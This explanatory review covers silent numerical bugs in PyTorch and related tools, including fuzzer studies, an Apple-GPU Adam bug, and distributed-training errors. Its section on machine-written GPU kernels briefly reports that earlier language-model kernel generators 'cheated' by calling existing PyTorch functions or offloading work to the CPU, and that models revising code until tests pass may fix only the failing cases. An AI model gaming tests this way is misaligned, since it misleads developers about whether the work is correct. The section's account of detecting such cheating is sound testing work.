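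Many bugs in compiled code give wrong results without raising an error. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) lists 11 bugs that its fuzzer found in PyTorch. Six made the compiler generate wrong code, all of them in Inductor, and five caused crashes. The fuzzer also found eight bugs in TVM, another compiler for neural networks, and all eight caused crashes. If this small sample is typical, a search for crashes alone would miss about half of the bugs in torch.compile.

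Counts of silent bugs need some care, because researchers use the word "silent" differently. The fuzzer in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) looks for new bugs that resemble ones in 7,466 past PyTorch issues. It found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7:

| Category | Bugs |
|---|---|
| A function does not work as expected | 14 |
| Wrong message displayed | 7 |
| Wrong output | 4 |
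| Wrong gradient | 1 |
| CPU and GPU disagree | 1 |
| Eager mode and one of PyTorch's two compilers disagree | 2 |
| Slow performance, or an error in saving and reloading | 2 |

Only eight of these clearly concern numerical results, although some of the 14 in the first row may too.

A kernel can also produce correct output despite a memory error, for example if it reads past the end of a tensor but doesn't use what it reads. Comparing outputs won't expose such an error, so finding it requires a tool that monitors memory. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports 13 new memory errors in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of them silent.

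Other fuzzers mostly look for different failures. For example, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) describes a bug in which PyTorch runs out of control on a valid request for combinations of 11 numbers, which nobody would mistake for a correct answer.

### What fuzzers miss in torch.compile

In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many real bugs fuzzers miss, using bugs that PyTorch's developers had already confirmed and fixed. They searched two years of reports about torch.compile and found 116 silent bugs with a known cause. They could reproduce 77 of them in public releases without special hardware.

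They then ran five fuzzers on the affected versions. They counted a fuzzer as having found a bug if one of its programs returned a wrong result before the fix and a correct one after it.

| Where the fault was | Bugs | Found by at least one fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Translating operators into simpler operations or code | 33 | 17 |
| Managing memory | 22 | 6 |
| Recording or reusing the program's operations | 15 | 0 |
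| Elsewhere, such as compiler settings | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 26 |

The best two fuzzers found 12 bugs each. Opera, one of the other three, found four by reusing existing library tests to test compilers.

Of the 16 operator bugs that every fuzzer missed, 13 involved a single operator that at least one fuzzer had called, but with arguments that did not trigger the bug. One bug in the study affected polygamma, a special function with an order n. The compiled version lacked the separate, more accurate formula that eager mode uses for n = 1, so only a call with n = 1 could reveal the difference.

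Some bugs appear only when a compiled program runs several times. In one example, a model returns the next number from the list (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7) each time it runs. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler had reused an old recording of the program even though the position in the list had changed. A test that compiled the model and ran it once would have passed.

The study doesn't show what share of bugs PyTorch's own tests catch. All 77 bugs had reached a release, so they are a sample of the bugs the tests missed. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of bugs the tests caught before release, which nobody counted.

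### Small changes to passing tests

Li and colleagues also built AlignGuard, a tool that starts from PyTorch's hand-written compiler tests. They took 341 tests from test_torchinductor.py in PyTorch 2.8.0 and confirmed that none revealed a wrong result. A language model then summarised what had triggered each of the 116 past bugs, and a smaller model altered the tests to create similar conditions.

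The altered tests exposed 23 new silent bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, labeled 14 high-priority and had fixed 10 by the time of the paper. Twelve of the 23 involved memory.

One of the memory bugs shows how little a test has to change. In simplified form, the program takes two matrices, x and y:

1. Double x.
2. Join x and y side by side to make a new matrix, c.
3. Swap the first two columns of c in place.
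4. Add x to the first two columns of c.

If the first row of x is (0, 1), doubling it gives (0, 2). Swapping the copy in c gives (2, 0), and adding x gives (2, 2). The compiled program returned (4, 0), which is (2, 0) added to itself. The compiler had evidently put x and c in the same memory, so the swap changed x as well.

The error appears only when a program combines a copy, a change in place and a later use of the original. AlignGuard found it by adding an in-place change to an existing test, which PyTorch's developers could also do systematically. (The altered tests came from gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, so a newer one might well find more.)

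### Judging kernels written by language models

Language models now write GPU kernels, and developers need a way to check which ones are correct. meta-pytorch's *BackendBench* does this with OpInfo tests and a second set of tests called FACTO. A developer supplies a kernel for each operator, and BackendBench uses these kernels in place of PyTorch's own. It also measures their speed on tensor shapes from popular models.

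According to meta-pytorch, a kernel that passes is "likely correct enough to merge". That is a stronger claim than PyTorch's developers make for OpInfo. The project's description doesn't include a figure for how often a passing kernel later turns out to be wrong.

*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* describes TritorX, the MTIA project's system for generating kernels. TritorX uses a language model to write a kernel, runs the tests, and sends any errors back to the model for another try. It allows up to three attempts with 15 model calls each. Over several large runs, it produced kernels that passed all the OpInfo tests for 481 of 568 operators.

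The project's tests run in bfloat16 and float16 as well as float32, whereas PyTorch's general comparison between devices, test_compare_cpu, normally picks only float32. Even so, when the developers tested the kernels on data from Meta's production models, they found problems in the kernels that OpInfo had missed. TritorX could then use the failed production tests as feedback to correct them.

Passing the tests is weaker evidence that a kernel is correct if a model revised it until it passed than if someone wrote it once and then tested it. The model may have fixed the general problem or only the cases that failed. To tell the two apart, a developer can hold back some tests and run them only once, on the final kernel.

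Earlier systems sometimes "cheated" by calling an existing PyTorch function or sending the work back to the CPU, which gives the right answer without a new kernel. Comparing outputs can't detect this, so TritorX scans the code for forbidden calls before testing it.

Other benchmarks for machine-written kernels check correctness much less thoroughly than OpInfo. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench* has 250 tasks based on PyTorch operations and covers only the forward pass, so a kernel's gradients don't affect its score. It tests each kernel on five random inputs of a single shape, according to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026). *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) attributes the high correctness rates reported for systems that generate kernels to a single loose test on a few random inputs.

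### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing directly measures how well a test suite catches faults. A developer introduces many small faults into a program, one at a time, and counts how many cause at least one test to fail. Unlike a count of bugs in a release, this count includes the faults that the tests catch.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports an experiment with 15 correct kernels and nine with planted mistakes of a kind that language models make, such as leaving out a square root. All nine faulty kernels passed a check that used one fixed shape. A stricter check ran each kernel 30 times in each of two dtypes, varied the shapes and compared the results with a float64 calculation. It rejected all nine and accepted all 15 correct kernels. The verdicts on a slightly larger set of kernels were the same on five kinds of Nvidia GPU.

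One planted fault was in softmax. A GPU kernel may process each row in blocks of a fixed size and fill any unused places. A softmax kernel has to fill them with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, but the faulty kernel used 0, whose exponential is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four places, each result should be 1/3, but the faulty kernel gives 1/4. Rows of 256 numbers left no places unused, so the kernel's results were correct. It failed 13 of 30 random cases, but none of 10 cases with only regular sizes.

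PyTorch's sample inputs would probably catch this fault, because standard dimensions such as 3 and 5 leave unused places in most blocks. They are less suited to catching another planted fault, in which a matrix multiplication kernel overwrites its running total instead of adding to it. Suppose the kernel adds up 32 terms at a time. It would return 32 for a sum of 64 ones, because it keeps only the second half, but it would get a sum of 20 ones right, because all the terms fit in one block. PyTorch's usual sample dimensions go up to only 20, so exposing this fault might take a hand-written test with a longer sum.

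PyTorch's tests would easily catch most of the other faults. For example, one kernel left out a factor of 0.5 in GELU, a common elementwise function. This doubles every result, so an input of 1 returns 1.68 instead of 0.84. A tolerance would have to be hundreds of times looser than even test_compare_cpu's to accept that error. The experiment therefore shows more about weak benchmarks than about PyTorch's tests.

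Nine faults are also too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. Even with a random sample, catching all nine would be compatible with missing up to 28 per cent of similar faults, and the researchers chose these nine rather than sampling them at random. The paper makes no claim about how often real models write faulty kernels.

### How to measure PyTorch's own tests

None of the experiments above plants faults in PyTorch's operators and then runs its full test suite on them. Such a study could plant about 100 faults in each of the eight classes of error in the previous section, which include errors that depend on shape, dtype or hardware. If the tests caught 80 per cent of the faults in a class, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a well-covered class from a poorly covered one.

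The faults should come from fixed rules applied at random places in the code, such as changing a sign, leaving out the last element or replacing one argument with its default. Otherwise the researchers might choose faults they expect the tests to catch or miss. Before counting, the researchers should remove changes that don't affect any result, such as swapping the two numbers in an addition.

Running every test on 800 versions of PyTorch would take a lot of computing time. The researchers could first run only the tests for the affected operator, then run the full suite only on the versions that pass. They should record which workflow first catches each fault. Running both modes of gradcheck would also show how many faults fast mode misses.

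The resulting estimate would apply only to accidental mistakes. Similarly, the bugs that fuzzers find prove that some untested inputs produce wrong results, but they don't show how often a deliberate change would pass the tests.

To study deliberate changes, PyTorch could ask a few engineers who have read the tests to try to write numerical changes that the tests miss, working in a private, unreleased copy of the code. The share of changes that passed would depend on the engineers' skill and time, so it wouldn't be a general rate. Learning which additional check exposed each change would be more useful. Reviewers should also read the changes, mixed in with genuine ones, to see how many they notice.

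## Numerical bugs that reached users

Users also find bugs that PyTorch's tests have missed. In *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch than years of using*, Simon (2025) describes one that took up days of work. A small network training on a MacBook's GPU stopped improving much too early. Simon had trained the same design many times with better results, and assumed the cause was a bad setting or a mistake in the training code. Changing the learning rate, layer sizes and loss function made no difference.

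### An encoder that never changed

The network was a sparse autoencoder, in which an encoder layer turns an input into a list of features and a decoder layer rebuilds the input from the strongest of them. When Simon looked at the weights, the decoder's were changing normally, but the encoder's were still exactly the same as their starting values.

The largest gradient in the encoder was 2.35 million, so missing gradients weren't the cause. The encoder's weights changed with plain gradient descent, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient from each weight, but not with the Adam optimizer.

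For each weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages, which both start at 0:

m = 0.9m + 0.1g  
s = 0.999s + 0.001g²

It corrects both for having started at 0 and then updates the weight, here with a learning rate of 0.001:

w = w − 0.001 × m / (√s + 10⁻⁸)

If the first gradient is 10, m becomes 1 and s becomes 0.1. The correction scales them up to 10 and 100, so the weight falls by 0.001 × 10 / 10 = 0.001.

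In Simon's encoder, the largest m was 196,000 but the largest s was exactly 0. Since s is an average of squared gradients, which can't cancel, it should not have been 0. The error should also have been obvious immediately, because with s at 0, the step in the example would be 0.001 × 10 / 10⁻⁸, or one million, and the weights would have exploded.

The weights did not change because a second operator had also failed. PyTorch's Adam updates s with addcmul_ and the weights with addcdiv_, which divides one tensor by another and adds a multiple of the result to its target. The underscore means the operator modifies its target in place. On Apple's GPUs, both operators left their target unchanged, so the failure of addcdiv_ hid the failure of addcmul_.

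The layout of the encoder's weights in memory triggered the bug. Simon's program had created them as the transpose of the decoder's weights, and PyTorch transposes a matrix by changing its strides, without moving any numbers. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) sits in memory as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The first row of its transpose is (1, 4), which PyTorch reads by stepping three places at a time. A tensor like this transpose, whose entries aren't in consecutive order in memory, is called non-contiguous.

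Adam's running averages inherited the same non-contiguous layout. For tensors with this layout, the GPU kernels calculated the right results but wrote them to a temporary buffer and never copied them back to the real tensor. The same kernels updated the decoder's weights correctly because those weights were contiguous.

Simon lists three remedies:

- make the weights contiguous when creating them;
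- upgrade to PyTorch 2.4 or later;
- upgrade to macOS 15, which supports non-contiguous tensors directly.

PyTorch's developers already had a report of the fault in issue 118115, from early 2024, about wrong addcdiv results on Apple's GPUs with non-contiguous tensors. In the forum thread *MPS working group*, someone hoping to contribute mentions trying to understand the issue. The fix came out with PyTorch 2.4 that July and is listed in one short line among hundreds in PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.4.0*, a copy of the release notes.

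Simon published the post in October 2025, more than a year after that release. A bug can keep affecting users long after developers fix it, because people keep using old versions and rarely check the release notes when a training run gives disappointing results.

### The test that wasn't running on Apple's GPUs

Several of PyTorch's generated tests vary the memory layout. *Adds reference vs. noncontiguous OpInfo test* introduced test_noncontiguous_samples, which immediately revealed that many sample inputs were wrongly reusing the same tensors. The test makes the inputs non-contiguous, but the operator normally writes its result to a new, contiguous tensor, so the test would have missed the fault even on an Apple GPU.

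The in-place form does write to an existing tensor. PyTorch's test_variant_consistency_eager compares it with the ordinary form, but the test's sample inputs would not usually have the layout that triggers the error.

The best match is test_out, which requires the output tensor to have the correct values and unchanged strides. It has included non-contiguous output tensors since PyTorch's *Expands OpInfo out= testing*. The in-place and out= forms of an operation normally share a kernel, so a kernel that wrote its result to the wrong place would leave the old contents in the output tensor and fail the test.

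PyTorch apparently hadn't turned this test on for Apple's GPUs (MPS). Shortly before the addcdiv fix, PyTorch's *[BE] [MPS] Fix `out` resize logic in `torch.where`* added a hand-written case to the MPS tests, with a note to remove it once OpInfo's `out` testing was enabled for MPS.

A suitable test therefore existed, and running it on one more kind of device could have caught the fault, without a tighter tolerance or unusual input.

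### Random numbers that never arrive

Simon found that, as of PyTorch 2.10, the same fault still affected random operators such as normal_ and uniform_ on versions of macOS before 15. These operators fill a tensor with random numbers, so if a program used one to set the starting weights in a non-contiguous tensor of zeros, the weights could remain zero.

Simon submitted a fix. A 2024 PyTorch pull request, *Fix random_mps_impl to accept non-contiguous tensors*, had already proposed having the kernel write to contiguous memory and then copy the results to the original tensor. Its merge failed when an MPS test job on macOS 12 failed.

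That proposal also originally deleted a test. The test required bernoulli, which draws zeros and ones, to raise an error if several entries of a tensor shared the same memory location. The contributor thought this requirement no longer applied. After a reviewer asked why the test had been removed, the contributor restored the case as an input that should now work.

Comparison tests rarely check the values that random operators produce, but a simple test would still catch this fault. It could fill a non-contiguous tensor with 7, call uniform_ to draw numbers between 0 and 1, and fail if any 7 remained.

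Other operators on Apple's GPUs had trouble with memory layout too:

| Operator | Condition in the release notes | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, LeakyReLU and Mish | Non-contiguous tensors | 2.4 |
| ELU | Strided tensors | 2.4 |
| addcdiv | Non-contiguous tensors | 2.4 |
| Batch normalization | Sliced inputs | 2.4.1 |

The first three rows come from the release notes for version 2.4, and the last from those for 2.4.1, which fixed regressions and silent errors. Four such similar bugs suggest a shared weakness in how the MPS kernels handled layout rather than unrelated mistakes. A layout test that ran over the whole registry would have been more useful than a new test for each operator.

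The problem also occurs outside Apple's GPUs. Version 2.4 also fixed an error in the backward pass of affine_grid, which creates coordinates for transforming images. The error occurred when the incoming gradient was non-contiguous. To catch it, a test has to vary the layout of the incoming gradient as well as the layout of the operator's inputs.

### Wrong gradients after a macOS update

PyTorch can start giving wrong answers without any change to its own code. On 2 April 2024, jtang98 (2024), in *[MPS] Gradient error with LeakyRELU/Mish/GELU + .sum() on 1D and scalar tensors*, reported that three common elementwise functions had wrong gradients on Apple's GPUs when a sum followed them. With an input of 3, the results were:

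| Function | Output at 3 | Gradient on the CPU | Gradient on MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | 2.9960 | 1.0119 | 3.0317 |
| Mish | 2.9865 | 1.0211 | 3.0496 |

The outputs follow from the functions' definitions, and the gradients are from jtang98's report. In every row, the MPS gradient equals the CPU gradient multiplied by the function's output. The backward kernel should have received a gradient of 1 from the sum, but it seems to have received the function's output instead.

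On macOS 14.4, a program that set the second entry of a tensor of three zeros to 1 and the third to 3 got (0, 3, 3) instead of (0, 1, 3). The value 3 had replaced the 1 while the program still needed it. According to the explanation of the fix, a change in macOS had altered how PyTorch's code for Apple's GPUs handled single numbers.

jtang98 found the gradient error by running the same few lines on both the CPU and the GPU. ReLU gave the right gradient, and so did all the functions when the input had two or more dimensions. A test using only matrices would have passed.

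PyTorch's developers merged a fix on 3 April and confirmed the next day that it solved the problem. The fix also made rms_norm, another operator, pass on macOS 14, which suggests that an existing test had been failing on that system. The description of the fix doesn't mention a new test for the three functions.

Tests of proposed changes can easily miss a bug like this, because a macOS update could introduce it without any pull request. The same PyTorch commit could pass on an older version of macOS and fail on a newer one. Rerunning the latest stable release's tests after each macOS update would catch such regressions in a version that users already have.

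### An error message from torch.where

The earlier bug in torch.where, issue 86239, led PyTorch's developers to improve their testing by running test_numpy_ref on Apple's GPUs. They found that the test failed on code from before the fix, with an error about mismatched tensor sizes.

At least in that test, the bug produced a message rather than silently returning a wrong number, so a user would have known which operator to suspect. The new test also compares values, so it can expose silent errors in the other operators it covers.

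The later change to torch.where went further and deleted the separate MPS routine that handled the whole operation. CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs now share the code that checks types and resizes the output, so tests on one kind of device give some evidence about the others. But comparing the devices no longer tests this shared code.

A compiled version of torch.where also had a bug. According to PyTorch's *[Inductor] Fix CPU vectorized implementation of mask calculation that breaks torch.where*, the compiler's code for processing several numbers at once on a CPU didn't account for broadcasting, in which PyTorch stretches a smaller tensor to match a larger one. The developers fixed the bug and added a test to test_torchinductor.py.

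### Number formats and very large tensors

Some bugs need a particular format or size. The notes for version 2.4 include these examples:

| Part of PyTorch | Condition |
|---|---|
| FlashAttention, a fast method for the attention step in language models | Large bfloat16 values gave NaN |
| Running totals on Apple's GPUs | Totals of true/false values overflowed |
| Copying on Apple's GPUs | Copies larger than 4 GB |
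| Fourier transforms on Apple's GPUs | The result lost its negative frequencies |

Comparing the output with NumPy's on a short signal would easily expose the missing frequencies. The copying error is much harder to trigger, because a 4 GB float32 tensor holds about a billion numbers, far more than OpInfo's usual sample inputs. The 4 GB limit suggests that a 32-bit counter overflowed, since such a counter can count only about 4.3 billion bytes. Testing one large copy takes little time but requires a machine with enough memory.

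The FlashAttention bug depends on both the number format and the input values. Random bfloat16 inputs near 1 wouldn't trigger it, and large float64 inputs wouldn't run the same kernel.

Developers sometimes know about an error while the tests still pass. In PyTorch's *test mps*, the gradients of masked softmax and two related functions are marked as expected failures in float32 and float16 on macOS versions before 13.3. According to the comments, the failures were due to "fast-math", a setting that lets a compiler rearrange calculations for speed but can make results less accurate, and macOS 13.3 fixed them. Users of older systems still had the less accurate gradients.

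The same file has expected failures that don't indicate a mistake. When a list contains equal numbers, a CPU and a GPU may sort them into different orders, both of which are correct. The sorted values match, but the positions don't, so the gradients go to different entries.

Another kind of failure affected test_float8_scale, which tests products of 8-bit floating-point matrices. It originally compared the result without scaling factors to the result with them. After a later change made the factors compulsory, the test compared two identical results and could no longer catch the scaling errors it was written to catch. A contributor noticed and proposed using a factor of 1 for one of the results. Deliberately adding a bug to the scaling code would also have revealed the problem.

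Users can also mistake correct behaviour for a bug. In the Apple developer forum thread *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)*, the poster blamed the new chip for NaN results in bfloat16. Someone who replied ran the minimal case on an M5 Max and got exact results for ordinary finite values, in rows of up to 33,554,432 numbers.

The reply gave two ways to produce the NaN. One was a row of only minus infinity, which can occur when a program masks every entry. Softmax usually begins by subtracting the largest value in the row, and minus infinity minus itself is undefined. The chip may still have a fault that was not reproduced in the reply, but the title's claim of a general regression needs more evidence.

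### Errors in distributed training

In distributed training, a library built on PyTorch can produce a wrong result even when every PyTorch operator works correctly. A well-known example is the training of BLOOM-176B, an open language model.

Groups of GPUs split each layer of the model between them, but every GPU in a group had its own copy of the layer normalization parameters. These copies should have stayed identical. But DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for large training jobs, clipped the gradients for these parameters on only one GPU in each group. Clipping shrinks gradients that are too large, so the GPUs updated their copies by different amounts and the copies drifted apart.

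The error went unnoticed for more than a week because each GPU adapted to its own copy, so the loss showed little sign of it. The differences between copies mattered most after training, when the copies would have to agree for the pieces to be combined into a single model. Comparing the copies after the first clipped step would have revealed the error, without requiring a reference model or a choice of tolerance.

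The 2025 paper *Training with Confidence* discusses this case and presents TrainCheck, a tool that automates such comparisons. TrainCheck records programs known to train correctly and looks for rules they all follow, for example, that certain parameters stay equal across workers. It then checks those rules while a new program trains.

The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training iteration. It also found six previously unknown bugs in training libraries. Even if the 20 errors had been a random sample, 18 detections would be compatible with a true detection rate of only about 70 per cent. TrainCheck infers its rules from existing programs, so it could miss an error present in all of them, such as a kernel that always returns results 1 per cent too small.

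Checking that weights with non-zero gradients change after an optimizer step would have caught Simon's frozen encoder almost immediately. The check takes little compute and requires no knowledge of memory layout.

TTrace, another tool from 2025, compares a distributed program with a trusted single-device version. It matches up the two programs' intermediate tensors, not just their final losses, so a developer can see where the difference begins. It also estimates how much of the difference rounding could explain, including in bfloat16 and 8-bit formats.

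TTrace's developers tested it on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's library for training large language models, where it detected 11 known bugs and three new ones. These bugs were in Megatron-LM rather than PyTorch, so the results show how useful the comparison is for distributed programs but don't measure how often PyTorch's own tests miss bugs.

PyTorch's own distributed code has had numerical bugs too. Version 2.4 fixed a bug in set_optimizer_state_dict, which restores an optimizer's saved state. With some optimizers, the function had also been changing the model's parameters.

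Weight decay could cause an error like this. An optimizer with weight decay shrinks every parameter at each step, even if the gradients are zero. If a function ran one step just to create the optimizer's state before filling it in, it would also shrink the parameters. With the default settings of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, that step would change a parameter of 1 to 0.99999.

That change is just small enough to pass PyTorch's default float32 comparison. Restoring a saved state shouldn't round the parameters, so a test can require their bits to be identical before and after.

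### Deliberate changes

PyTorch's developers sometimes change numerical results on purpose and announce the change. PyTorch 1.7 used TF32 by default for matrix multiplication on recent Nvidia GPUs, and version 1.12 turned that default off. TF32 can change each float32 input by up to about 0.05 per cent, far more than ordinary float32 rounding. In version 2.4, PyTorch switched to SLEEF, a library of fast mathematical functions, by default on Macs with Apple chips. Such a switch can change the last digits of results even if both libraries are accurate.

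There is no well-documented public case of someone secretly changing PyTorch's numerical results. Known attacks on software packages have usually had other aims. In December 2022, some people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds received a malicious package with the same name as torchtriton, a PyTorch dependency. The malicious package collected files and system information and sent them to an outside server. In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python library for using language models from many providers, and stole credentials.

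These attacks show that altered packages can reach machine learning developers, but they provide little evidence about how long a numerical change would go undetected. Stolen data has to leave the machine, and someone may notice the network traffic or the misuse of a password. A kernel that returned slightly different numbers would send no data, and the differences could be mistaken for rounding.

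The absence of known cases is also weak evidence that nobody has tried. A company that found such a change in its private copy of PyTorch might not publish the details, and a change that nobody found would not be reported.

### Which bugs get reported

Most of the clearest cases involved large errors, such as weights that never moved, gradients three times too big, or missing frequencies. The drift in BLOOM's parameters was less obvious, but there were several copies that should have matched and could be compared. A small error in a single result is harder to notice because there is no other copy to compare it with.

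If addcdiv_ had applied 98 per cent of each step in Simon's encoder, the effect would have been the same as lowering the encoder's learning rate by 2 per cent. The weights would have changed, the loss would have fallen almost normally, and Simon would probably not have written the post.

Users also tend to suspect their own work first. Simon spent days changing settings and rewriting code before looking at PyTorch, and found the frozen weights partly because the model was small enough to inspect every parameter. Someone training a much larger model might have changed the optimizer or the initial weights, seen an improvement and moved on without reporting the PyTorch bug.

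The same bias affects the record from CI. During the development of version 2.4, target determination cut the time developers waited for test results by about 25 per cent, but it also led to about 15 reverts of merged changes. Those mistakes can be counted because developers found them after merging. A mistake that no test covers is missing from the count, because it doesn't lead to a revert however many tests run.

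The number of reported bugs can't give a detection rate. The many reports about Apple's GPUs are good evidence that the tests for those kernels had gaps, but another device with fewer reports might have fewer errors, or fewer people might have checked its results. To find out which, developers would have to run the same comparisons on both devices, including on calculations that nobody has complained about.
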